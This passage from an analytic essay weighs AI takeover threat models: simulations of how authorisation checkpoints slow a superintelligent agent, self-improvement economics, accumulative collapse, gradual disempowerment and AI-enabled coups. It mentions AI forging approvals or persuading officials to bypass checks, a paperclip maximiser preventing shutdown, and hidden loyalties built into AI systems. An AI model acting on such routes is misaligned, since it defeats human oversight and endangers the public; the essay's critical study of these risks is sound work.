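| T2 | It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it does not (T2b). |
| T3 | If it does not, it gains the knowledge fast (T3a) or slowly (T3b). |
| T4 | It turns knowledge into control over something catastrophic, fast (T4a) or slowly (T4b). |
| T5 | Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe. |
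| T6 | It misuses this ability fast (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c). |

His formula is:

T1 ∧ (T2a ∨ (T2b ∧ T3a)) ∧ T4a ∧ T5 ∧ T6a → catastrophe

These conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but Luuk accepts that a catastrophe could also come about slowly or by accident. He concentrates on T3a and T4a, the steps where Bostrom expects intelligence to supply whatever is missing, and does not multiply the probabilities of the steps in the chain.

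To study them, Luuk simulated an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. In the harder settings, it faces 100 real hypotheses, a tenth of which it has already confirmed, and 900 useless ones. It can test some hypotheses only after it has confirmed others. Intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β*, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. The speed-up *M* that a more intelligent agent has over a less intelligent one is therefore:

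*M* = (*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*r*) ÷ (*β*₂ + (1 − *β*₂)*r*)

Here *β*₁ belongs to the more intelligent agent. Luuk gives his superintelligent agent a *β* of 0.9 and his ordinary one 0.1.

| Productive share *r* | Superintelligent agent picks well | Ordinary agent picks well | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 14.5% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
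| Almost 0 | 90% | 10% | 9.0 |

Intelligence helps most when good hypotheses are rare, but the speed-up can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine. Luuk thinks this creates a dilemma for people who believe in a fast takeoff. If the remaining problems are easy, ordinary researchers solve them nearly as quickly as a superintelligence would, and if they are hard, the superintelligence has a large advantage but each discovery still has to wait for a test.

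He then ran the simulation in digital settings, where a test takes 1 unit of time, and in physical ones, where it takes 100. Some runs included ten checkpoints at which the agent had to wait for authorisation. These are the average times to finish all the available discoveries:

| Setting | Ordinary (0.1) | Superintelligent (0.9) | Perfect chooser (1.0) | Speed-up, 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
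| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with checkpoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with checkpoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes that no amount of intelligence eliminates the wait for experiments, and that authorisation delays remove most of a superintelligent agent's advantage in digital work. He recommends that governments and companies restrict what AI systems can do and find out, and rely less on limiting how intelligent they are.

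### How much the model's assumptions decide

The ninefold ceiling comes from two numbers that Luuk chose. Nobody knows a human scientist's *β*. With an ordinary agent's *β* set to 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and the speed-up in his digital setting was about 54. The gap between 902 and 9.4 also comes mostly from his assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long.

His claim that checkpoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately is true only in relative terms. In the digital setting, checkpoints add about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and about 56 to the ordinary agent's. Even with checkpoints, the superintelligent agent finishes well before the ordinary one does without them. People trying to stop it would care about the extra time they gain, which is less than the fall in its speed advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 suggests.

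Luuk calls the fixed length of a test his strongest assumption. A clever researcher can design one experiment that answers several questions, run tests side by side, or build a better instrument. The first human genome took an international project about 13 years to sequence, and current machines can sequence one in about a day. Luuk replies that researchers must first test any new method at the old speed. This is a good point. Suppose nine discoveries take 100 units of time each, or 900 in total. If the third is an instrument that cuts later tests to 10 units, the total falls to 360. The agent still spends 300 units getting to the instrument, so the bottleneck is weaker but doesn't disappear.

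AI has already changed some experimental work in this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while laboratory work could take months or years. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades. An AI that started with those results might need few new experiments to design something dangerous, which is Luuk's condition T2a.

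The assumption about checkpoints matters more for a takeover. Luuk's agent always waits for permission. It never forges an approval, breaks into the authorising computer or persuades the official to sign, so the simulation can't show whether a capable system would do these things. Luuk separately argues that a safeguard fails quickly only if it has a flaw that the AI finds and exploits before anyone responds, and that this depends on the particular safeguard. He is right that superintelligence does not logically guarantee such a flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect one, and the AI break-ins of 2026 show that some real barriers have such flaws.

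The formula behind Luuk's recommendations has a similar problem. He writes an agent's competence as *I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*, where intelligence, knowledge and control each run from 0 to 1. A small increase in intelligence raises competence by at most the same amount, and a small increase in control raises it by at least the same amount. The formula therefore makes control matter at least as much as intelligence, regardless of the evidence. Luuk describes it as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The formula also treats the three as separate inputs, whereas the single-driver claim is that intelligence *produces* knowledge and control.

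Luuk's argument is strongest against the version of the single-driver story in which an AI invents new physical weapons within days. It is much weaker against an AI that works through computers or takes over existing weapons, and Luuk concedes that digital work is the main exception.

### Does capability arrive in jumps?

Even if a large enough jump would be sufficient for a takeover, AI might never make one. The 2026 results that look most like a jump are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

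The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose much more steadily. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That rise of about 16 points a year is close to the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, even though Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that people heralded Astra as a "generational leap".

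Both results can be right. A model that is slightly too weak for a puzzle fails it, and a slightly stronger one passes, so scores on any one test tend to stay near zero, rise steeply and then flatten near 100%. The odds, meaning the score divided by its shortfall from 100%, are a better measure of the underlying change. From March to July, the odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose about 86-fold, roughly tripling each month. From July to September, they rose almost fourfold in six weeks, which is nearly the same monthly rate. Three scores from different companies can't establish a trend, but they fit fast, steady progress at least as well as a sudden leap.

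On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran inside software with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, but the gap between the two scores means that better software around a model can greatly improve its performance without new training. Someone who watched only for new models would miss this kind of jump.

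Steady progress can still be dangerous. An AI's hacking skill, like the fertiliser in the lake, could grow by the same amount each month until it is enough to defeat a safeguard that every bank uses. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, said publicly in September that he now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

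### AI that improves AI

The past record would be a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

He also wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 19 others. The paper cites Anthropic's own report that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people now do leading-edge AI research. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because many copies of an AI system can run at once.

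Dong (2026), in a Chinese article for Wallstreetcn, sets out their main calculation. It depends on the return to research, *r*, which differs from Luuk's *r*. If *r* is above 1, an increase in research effort improves AI enough to produce a proportionally larger increase in effort, so progress accelerates. Studies of three areas of AI research put *r* at about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI took over all the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could reach ten times today's rate in about a year and a half.

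Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the process has already become self-sustaining. They define this as acceleration that would continue even if companies added no more people or computers. Their basic condition is:

*s* + *a* × *b* > 1

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Building on earlier discoveries directly changes the rate of further improvement by *s*%. AI capability also rises by *b*%, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvement by *a*%. The total change in the rate is therefore *s* + *ab* percent. With invented values of 0.5 for *s*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.6 for *a*, the total is 0.8%, and growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, raising *a* to 1.2, the total would be 1.1%, and growth would accelerate.

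Using the Epoch index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet the condition. They put the actual figure at about 9% since AI coding agents arrived. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hinton and his co-authors calculate what could happen after AI takes over the research, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate what is happening while people still do much of it. A high return to research has little effect on the feedback loop if AI contributes only a small part of the effort.

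Cunningham and colleagues also explain why Good was wrong to think that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Discoveries can get harder to make, and shortages of computers, data or human judgement can slow progress. Progress can also come in what they call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours of computing. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5. The whole job is then slightly less than twice as fast, and further work on the same process can save at most another half hour.

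They also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, but improve much less at tasks that are harder to check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a much broader acceleration, in which AI researchers compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. For physical technology, that would require overcoming the wait for experiments that Luuk describes. A narrow acceleration could still be enough for a takeover. AI might get better at hacking as it gets better at improving algorithms, because a computer can often tell at once whether a hacking attempt worked.

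None of these estimates supports a takeoff within days. A tenfold increase over eighteen months would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but governments and rival companies would have time to notice it. The increase could still widen a small lead. If two companies were three months apart and both worked at ten times today's pace, the gap would equal 30 months of present progress, about the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. That lead would be very valuable commercially, but it might not be decisive, since a better model does not by itself disarm a rival that has nuclear weapons.

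### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that greater capability does not automatically give an AI more power. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Useful products come after better models, and organisations take longer still to change their habits, especially where mistakes can kill people. In their view, a model's power depends on what people allow it to do, so its test scores are a poor measure of that power.

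Narayanan and Kapoor also think businesses have good reasons to keep control of AI. A company that gives an unreliable system too much freedom will lose money, customers or its licence. Managers can limit the system's permissions, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs without reviewing every decision it makes. If they are right, people will largely control the conditions for a takeover that Bostrom expects intelligence to supply, and a takeover would require both a capable AI and many people giving up control.

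The history of electricity is good evidence that organisations adopt new technology slowly. It is weaker evidence about control, because electricity does not try to get around safeguards, as an AI might. AI companies also fit the theory poorly. They need no regulator's approval to use a new model in their own research, and the rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic took five months. This matters because the loop that Good described begins in their laboratories.

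Luuk's proposals depend on the same human choices. He wants AI systems to advise by default and act only with explicit approval. But he acknowledges that commercial pressure pushes companies to grant broad permissions and remove approval steps that slow work down. Removing those steps would leave an AI with fewer safeguards to overcome.

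## Could many smaller failures add up to a loss of human control?

A company that removes approval steps to save time makes its AI systems a little harder to control. If enough organisations do this, people could lose control of AI without any system making a leap in capability or trying to seize power. Researchers have described two main ways this could happen. In one, many separate harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In the other, the economy, culture and the state keep working but gradually stop depending on people.

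### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew the standard distinction between decisive and accumulative AI existential risk in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Under the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from superintelligent AI is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently reduces humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

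Her main example of decisive risk is Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power plants because they help it make more paperclips, and it stops people from switching it off. Each gain makes the next one easier. Its growth has no check like the one on predators, which go hungry when they eat too much of their prey.

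Kasirzadeh identifies three differences between the hypotheses:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each cause local disruptions |
| Spread | Quickly reaches almost every part of society | Follows particular links between some parts of society |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction from the start | Disruptions interact and slowly reduce resilience |

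Under the accumulative hypothesis, failures build up until a shock triggers collapse, so the collapse can be as sudden as under the decisive hypothesis. Both hypotheses could be true of the same catastrophe if a superintelligent system attacked a society that simpler AI systems had already weakened.

Kasirzadeh also wants to connect researchers who study existential risk with those who study AI ethics, since the two groups often work separately. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his worries about existential risk from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some harms that ethics researchers study, such as misinformation and mass surveillance, could be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

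### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Five kinds of harm have been building up:

1. AI systems manipulate people with personalised propaganda and adjust it to their reactions. People who have fallen for one false story become easier to fool again, and reasonable public debate is almost impossible.
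2. Life becomes less secure. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. People can't tell a real document, or a message from a friend, from a fake.
3. Democracies and dictatorships both carry out mass surveillance. People trust their governments less and censor themselves even when nobody is watching.
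4. The economy becomes unstable. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. The world has split into American and Chinese economic blocs, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.
5. Governments and companies infringe people's rights, for instance by using AI to single out some groups for unfair scrutiny.

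Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, the unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that they struggle to restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

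By Mackie's test of whether the result would have happened anyway, the storm may need only three of its five conditions. Insecurity makes the attack possible, unstable markets turn a blackout into an economic crash, and distrust delays the recovery. The new germs play no part in the ending, and the ending would be much the same without the unfair scrutiny.

The trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, is also much larger than the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh says could bring down a fragile society. Such blackouts would be a disaster for any society, so the story does not show how much the earlier harms contributed. A better illustration would use a shock that the world could absorb in 2025 but not in 2040.

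More convincingly, the story has the same developments produce both the vulnerability and the trigger. The final attack follows years of increasingly sophisticated ones. Suppose a severe attack has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a 2% chance of ruining society if it happens. The yearly risk of ruin is then 0.1%. If AI makes such an attack three times as likely to happen and ten times as likely to ruin society when it does, the yearly risk rises thirtyfold, to 3%.

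The story ends in the collapse of civilisation but not in an AI takeover, because no AI system gains power over humanity. Kasirzadeh does not specify who planned the attack. People would probably lose control of many AI systems in the chaos, but that would be a result of the collapse and not its cause.

### Kasirzadeh's replies to two objections

One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or permanently limiting its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. She gives COVID-19 as an example.

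The pandemic supports only part of her reply. Within months, connections between countries spread both the virus and the research that produced vaccines within a year, and no major state collapsed. Such connections explain how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why it would be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely, and notes that Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people. For a collapse to last, something would have to keep preventing recovery, such as AI systems that survivors could not switch off, and Kasirzadeh's story includes nothing like this.

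Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to use, because nobody can track how so many small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, since it reflects how AI interacts with society and would help researchers decide what to monitor. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to international controls on nuclear weapons.

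But a realistic model can include too much detail to be useful. Anyone monitoring these risks needs to know how much disruption is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later research. She acknowledges that nobody yet has good methods for calculating how small risks combine. The warning signs ecologists use for lakes require long records and slowly rising stress, and AI may change society too quickly for either.

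### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human interests for two reasons. People deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to do the work and make the decisions, which limits how badly human needs can be neglected. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

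AI could end that dependence in the economy by doing most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that switched to AI. Suppose a country has an annual income of 100 units, of which workers receive 60 as wages. If AI triples the income to 300 and total wages stay at 60, workers are no poorer, but their share falls from 60% to 20%. Firms then have less reason to build flats for workers and more reason to build data centres for other firms. If those firms also bid up the price of land and energy, wages may eventually no longer cover food and rent. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative when people lose influence without falling into poverty, and absolute when they can no longer meet their basic needs.

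Culture has so far depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so beliefs that badly harmed their followers tended to lose followers. AI systems can create and spread ideas without this check, and many people may come to prefer AI companions to human ones. Ideas could then spread widely even if they harmed nearly everyone who heard them.

In government, software could draft laws, assess benefit claims and advise judges, until officials no longer understood the decisions they were approving. The state might also stop needing its citizens as soldiers or taxpayers. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government did.

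Each of these changes would speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying and advertising to win weaker rules that let them automate faster. Governments can use AI to influence opinion, which makes it harder for their opponents to organise. People who lose their wages may come to rely on state payments just as the state is losing its reasons to look after them.

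Kulveit and colleagues therefore think people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it. Voters normally use the state to correct the economy, but AI would be weakening their influence over both. This could happen even if no AI system had bad intentions and every system did exactly what its owner wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual systems obey their designers would not be enough to prevent it.

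*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats Kasirzadeh's collapse and gradual disempowerment as one pathway. Its definition includes a triggering event, as hers does, but its flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues and ends with people who have lost their jobs and can't afford to survive. The two dangers are worth distinguishing because they need different precautions. Backup generators would help a society survive an attack on its power grid, but they would not give a government any reason to listen to citizens it no longer needed.

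### One driver or three failing systems?

Gradual disempowerment involves three systems but may have only one driver. Kulveit and colleagues write that the loss of influence would be "centrally driven" by machines that can outcompete people in almost every role. If *R* is the replacement of people by AI, and *E*, *C* and *S* are the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, their argument is roughly:

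*R* → *E* ∧ *C* ∧ *S*

Bostrom's argument about superintelligence has the same structure, except that his AI takes power for its own ends. In this scenario, people gradually give power to AI because each step is profitable or convenient.

However, *R* is enough only under certain other conditions. Suppose every citizen owned an equal share of the companies that run AI and could not sell it. Even if wages then fell to zero, ordinary people would still control much of the country's spending. Governments could also reserve some jobs for people, especially if rival countries agreed to do the same. Concentrated ownership and unrestrained competition are therefore also part of the cause. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition tends to defeat such measures, because those who keep people lose out to those who replace them.

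Whether the model has one driver therefore depends on whether governments could restrain that competition. The three systems also matter separately, because people can use their influence over one to regain influence over another. People would probably lose influence permanently only if all three systems failed, which is more likely because the failures share a cause.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a different driver, governments' tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo calls the result a "single causal chain", in which governments rely more on AI, officials lose the skills to challenge it, and the dependence becomes permanent. But the process stops if any step fails to happen, so this is a multi-factor model unless each step makes the next unavoidable. Sahoo simulates the process, but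 the results depend on the equations chosen and are not evidence that it will happen.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people would do in response. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down. He thinks this makes them technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as developing by its own logic while society merely adapts.

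Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, emphasises that people respond to what they believe is happening, as they do in a bank run. If the public blames AI for a wave of job losses, it may turn against AI companies even if bad management caused them.

Such beliefs can lead to organised action. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt companies' training data. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

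He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Personal relationships with AI could strengthen both sides. People may grow attached to an AI companion and defend it, but they also tend to resist anything that seems to restrict their freedom.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would proceed the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate. Such differences could last a long time. A political decision or a war can also determine which version of a technology is adopted, as happened with railway gauges. Britain chose a standard gauge by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War sped up its adoption in the United States.

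His main proposal concerns the "technological singularity", a supposed threshold at which AI begins to transform itself and the world. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that happens because people expect this threshold to arrive. Protests or slow regulation would count only if they became powerful enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. A social singularity could come before the technological one and even prevent it, in which case people's expectation of superintelligence would have helped stop it from arriving. But a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades.

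### How much of the accumulative view survives?

Jedlička overstates how much the two accounts leave out. The zigzag line in Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance, though their governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and explain why AI might weaken it. Jedlička's main disagreement with both accounts is about whether resistance would work.

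Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist new technology, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the textile industry continued to mechanise. The Swing rioters did slow the spread of threshing machines, according to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites. The American screenwriters also won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months. In both successes, employers still needed the protesters, since farmers needed labourers at harvest time and studios needed scripts. These cases fit the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose this kind of leverage as AI replaces them.

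A simple model with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose AI takes 2 percentage points of human influence in each of the three systems every year. Each system also loses an extra amount equal to 5% of the influence already lost in each of the other two. Resistance wins back a fraction *r* of the lost influence each year. If *L* is the percentage lost so far, which is the same in all three systems, the loss a year later is:

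*L* + 2 + 0.1*L* − *rL*

With steady resistance, *r* is always 0.2. With weakening resistance, *r* starts at 0.2 but shrinks in proportion to the influence people have left, so it is 0.1 once they have lost half. The results, as percentages of human influence lost, are:

| Year | Separate systems, no resistance | Linked systems, no resistance | Linked systems, steady resistance | Linked systems, weakening resistance |
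|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 13 | 14 |
| 20 | 40 | 100 | 18 | 23 |
| 40 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

Steady resistance stops the loss of human control at 20%, but resistance that weakens over time only delays a complete loss. After ten years the two cases differ by one percentage point, so early success would be little evidence that people could keep control permanently.

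Resistance can also do harm. Jedlička himself warns that political polarisation can pass a threshold and start to reinforce itself. In Kasirzadeh's story, riots and wars help destroy society. A violent struggle over AI could therefore slow gradual disempowerment while making an accumulative collapse more likely.

Jedlička accepts that AI could still disempower humanity, and he does not rule out a sudden takeover. Past societies often corrected their mistakes, but he warns against assuming that humanity will be as lucky with AI that is more intelligent than people. He admits that he has not given a full method for predicting which path society will take. His theory is also hard to test because public alarm could stop AI, speed it up or have no lasting effect.

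His criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment would be smooth and worldwide more than the claim that it could happen. To show that disempowerment would be global and permanent, Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why resistance would fail in every major region. Their best answer is that countries compete, so one that restricted AI might fall behind the others. But nobody has yet tested this prediction about economics and politics.

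### What evidence would settle the question?

The accumulative hypothesis predicts that society will become less able to recover from AI accidents. A growing number of accidents would not by itself support it, because more use of any technology usually means more accidents. Technicians repaired most of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 within ten days. If a similar failure in the 2030s took months to repair because staff no longer knew how to work without AI, that would be evidence of declining resilience. The hypothesis would also gain support if failures began to spread between industries that used to fail separately. It would lose support if AI became common in hospitals, banks and power companies while recovery times stayed the same or improved.

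To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have in each system. In the economy, an obvious measure is the share of national income paid as wages. A fall in that share would support only the first part of their argument, and the political response would matter more. If voters then demanded and won higher taxes on AI profits, the state would be correcting the economy, something Kulveit and colleagues expect to become harder. Their theory would look stronger if large majorities repeatedly demanded such taxes and failed to get them.

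Comparisons between countries could show whether loss of control has a single driver. If people lost influence at about the same rate in countries with similar levels of automation but very different laws, replacing human labour would seem to be enough to cause the loss. If people in some of those countries kept control, laws and institutions would be part of the explanation. The strongest evidence against gradual disempowerment would be a country that restricted AI for decades and stayed as rich and secure as its rivals, because Kulveit and colleagues expect such a country to fall behind.

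## Would AI remove the need for loyal elites and soldiers?

Kulveit and colleagues describe how automation could, as a side effect, leave governments no longer needing people. A ruler or a group of plotters could also pursue that result deliberately. Everyone who has held or seized power so far has depended on many others to obey, so a government's survival can depend on whether elites stay united and security forces stay loyal. If AI systems could fight, police, administer and plan, a ruler could do without most of those people. The government's survival might then depend on one condition instead of several, namely who or what controls the AI.

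### Three ways to do without accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought made this argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They worry mostly about people who are already powerful, such as heads of government, military commanders and the heads of AI companies.

A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey that leader alone. Human soldiers can shoot over people's heads, and officials can resign, leak a plan or deliberately lose paperwork. An AI workforce loyal to one person removes the check that subordinates provide by being able to refuse orders. The loyalty need not be secret. A president could present the change as a way to save money and make the civil service more responsive, and many voters might approve.

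A hidden loyalty is a disposition to serve someone other than the apparent owner, built into an AI system during development. An army could buy a system that obeys its officers for years and then sides with an executive at the company that made it. Plotters would then need fewer human accomplices, which lowers the risk of exposure. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 5% chance of giving it away. A plot that needs 20 people has a 64% chance of exposure, while one that needs two has about a 10% chance. Davidson and his co-authors add that AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering might be enough for several generations.

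The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to a system far better than any other at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Plotters normally have to recruit specialists, who may refuse, and their opponents can hire specialists of similar skill. Exclusive access removes both checks. Like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Davidson worked on that subject before he turned to coups, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

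Plotters would not have to automate a whole army. Davidson and his co-authors note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, provided the other forces did not intervene. Singh argues that officers in a coup join the side they expect to win. A few hundred machines that were certain not to desert could occupy the ministries and the main broadcasting station, which could convince the human officers that the coup had already succeeded. In that case the plotters would still need the soldiers' loyalty, but AI would make it easier to win over.

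Automation also creates a new way for a ruler to lose control of an army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an automated force could give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks only destroy or disable. Insiders could also seize control through instructions they had planted earlier. A dictator who automates the army because he distrusts his generals will therefore have to trust the people who secure its software.

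### What oil states show

Some governments already depend less than others on their citizens, at least for money. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil a rentier state. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argue that AI could put most governments in this position. They cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour:

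(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and capital would include AI systems. *ε* measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink as the tax rises. If *ε* is 1, the maximum is about 38% when capital's share is 40%, 17% when it is 80%, and 5% when it is 95%.

A government in the last situation could still be rich, because it could tax the owners of AI. Irwin and colleagues worry, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that such a state would neglect its citizens. The tax on AI use that Irwin and colleagues propose only partly avoids this problem, since it would also make the state depend on AI for revenue. Final consumers would pay the tax, which helps because the government would then need people who could afford to buy things.

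Irwin and colleagues overstate the evidence from oil states when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This may have been true of Venezuela at its worst, but the two Gulf monarchies are wealthy. Their rulers don't need their citizens' taxes, but still spend heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care to keep the population quiet.

It isn't clear that oil makes governments autocratic either. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that rising resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. If AI income works the same way, its political effects will depend largely on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

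For coups, the more important limit of the comparison with oil states is that a ruler who can pay soldiers with oil money still needs them. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil in 1979, as did Muammar Gaddafi of Libya in 2011, but the shah's army eventually declared itself neutral and many of Gaddafi's units changed sides. AI might give a ruler both an income without taxpayers and a force without soldiers. No oil state has had such a force, so the record of oil states probably understates the danger from AI.

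### How much of the work AI did in 2026

In 2026, armed forces use AI mainly to help people make decisions. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that US defence and security agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. By May, the Pentagon had also agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, in its classified systems. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the United States used Claude in its war with Iran.

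AI is also moving closer to the use of force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes commercial systems that assign tasks to drones and propose how to find and strike a target. A large US programme aims to combine data from all the armed services and use AI to interpret it, so that commanders can act faster. It also covers nuclear command and communications. In 2025 government auditors were still recommending that the Pentagon create a way to measure the programme's progress. Drones now do much of the killing in Ukraine, but people build, load and launch them, and steer most of them.

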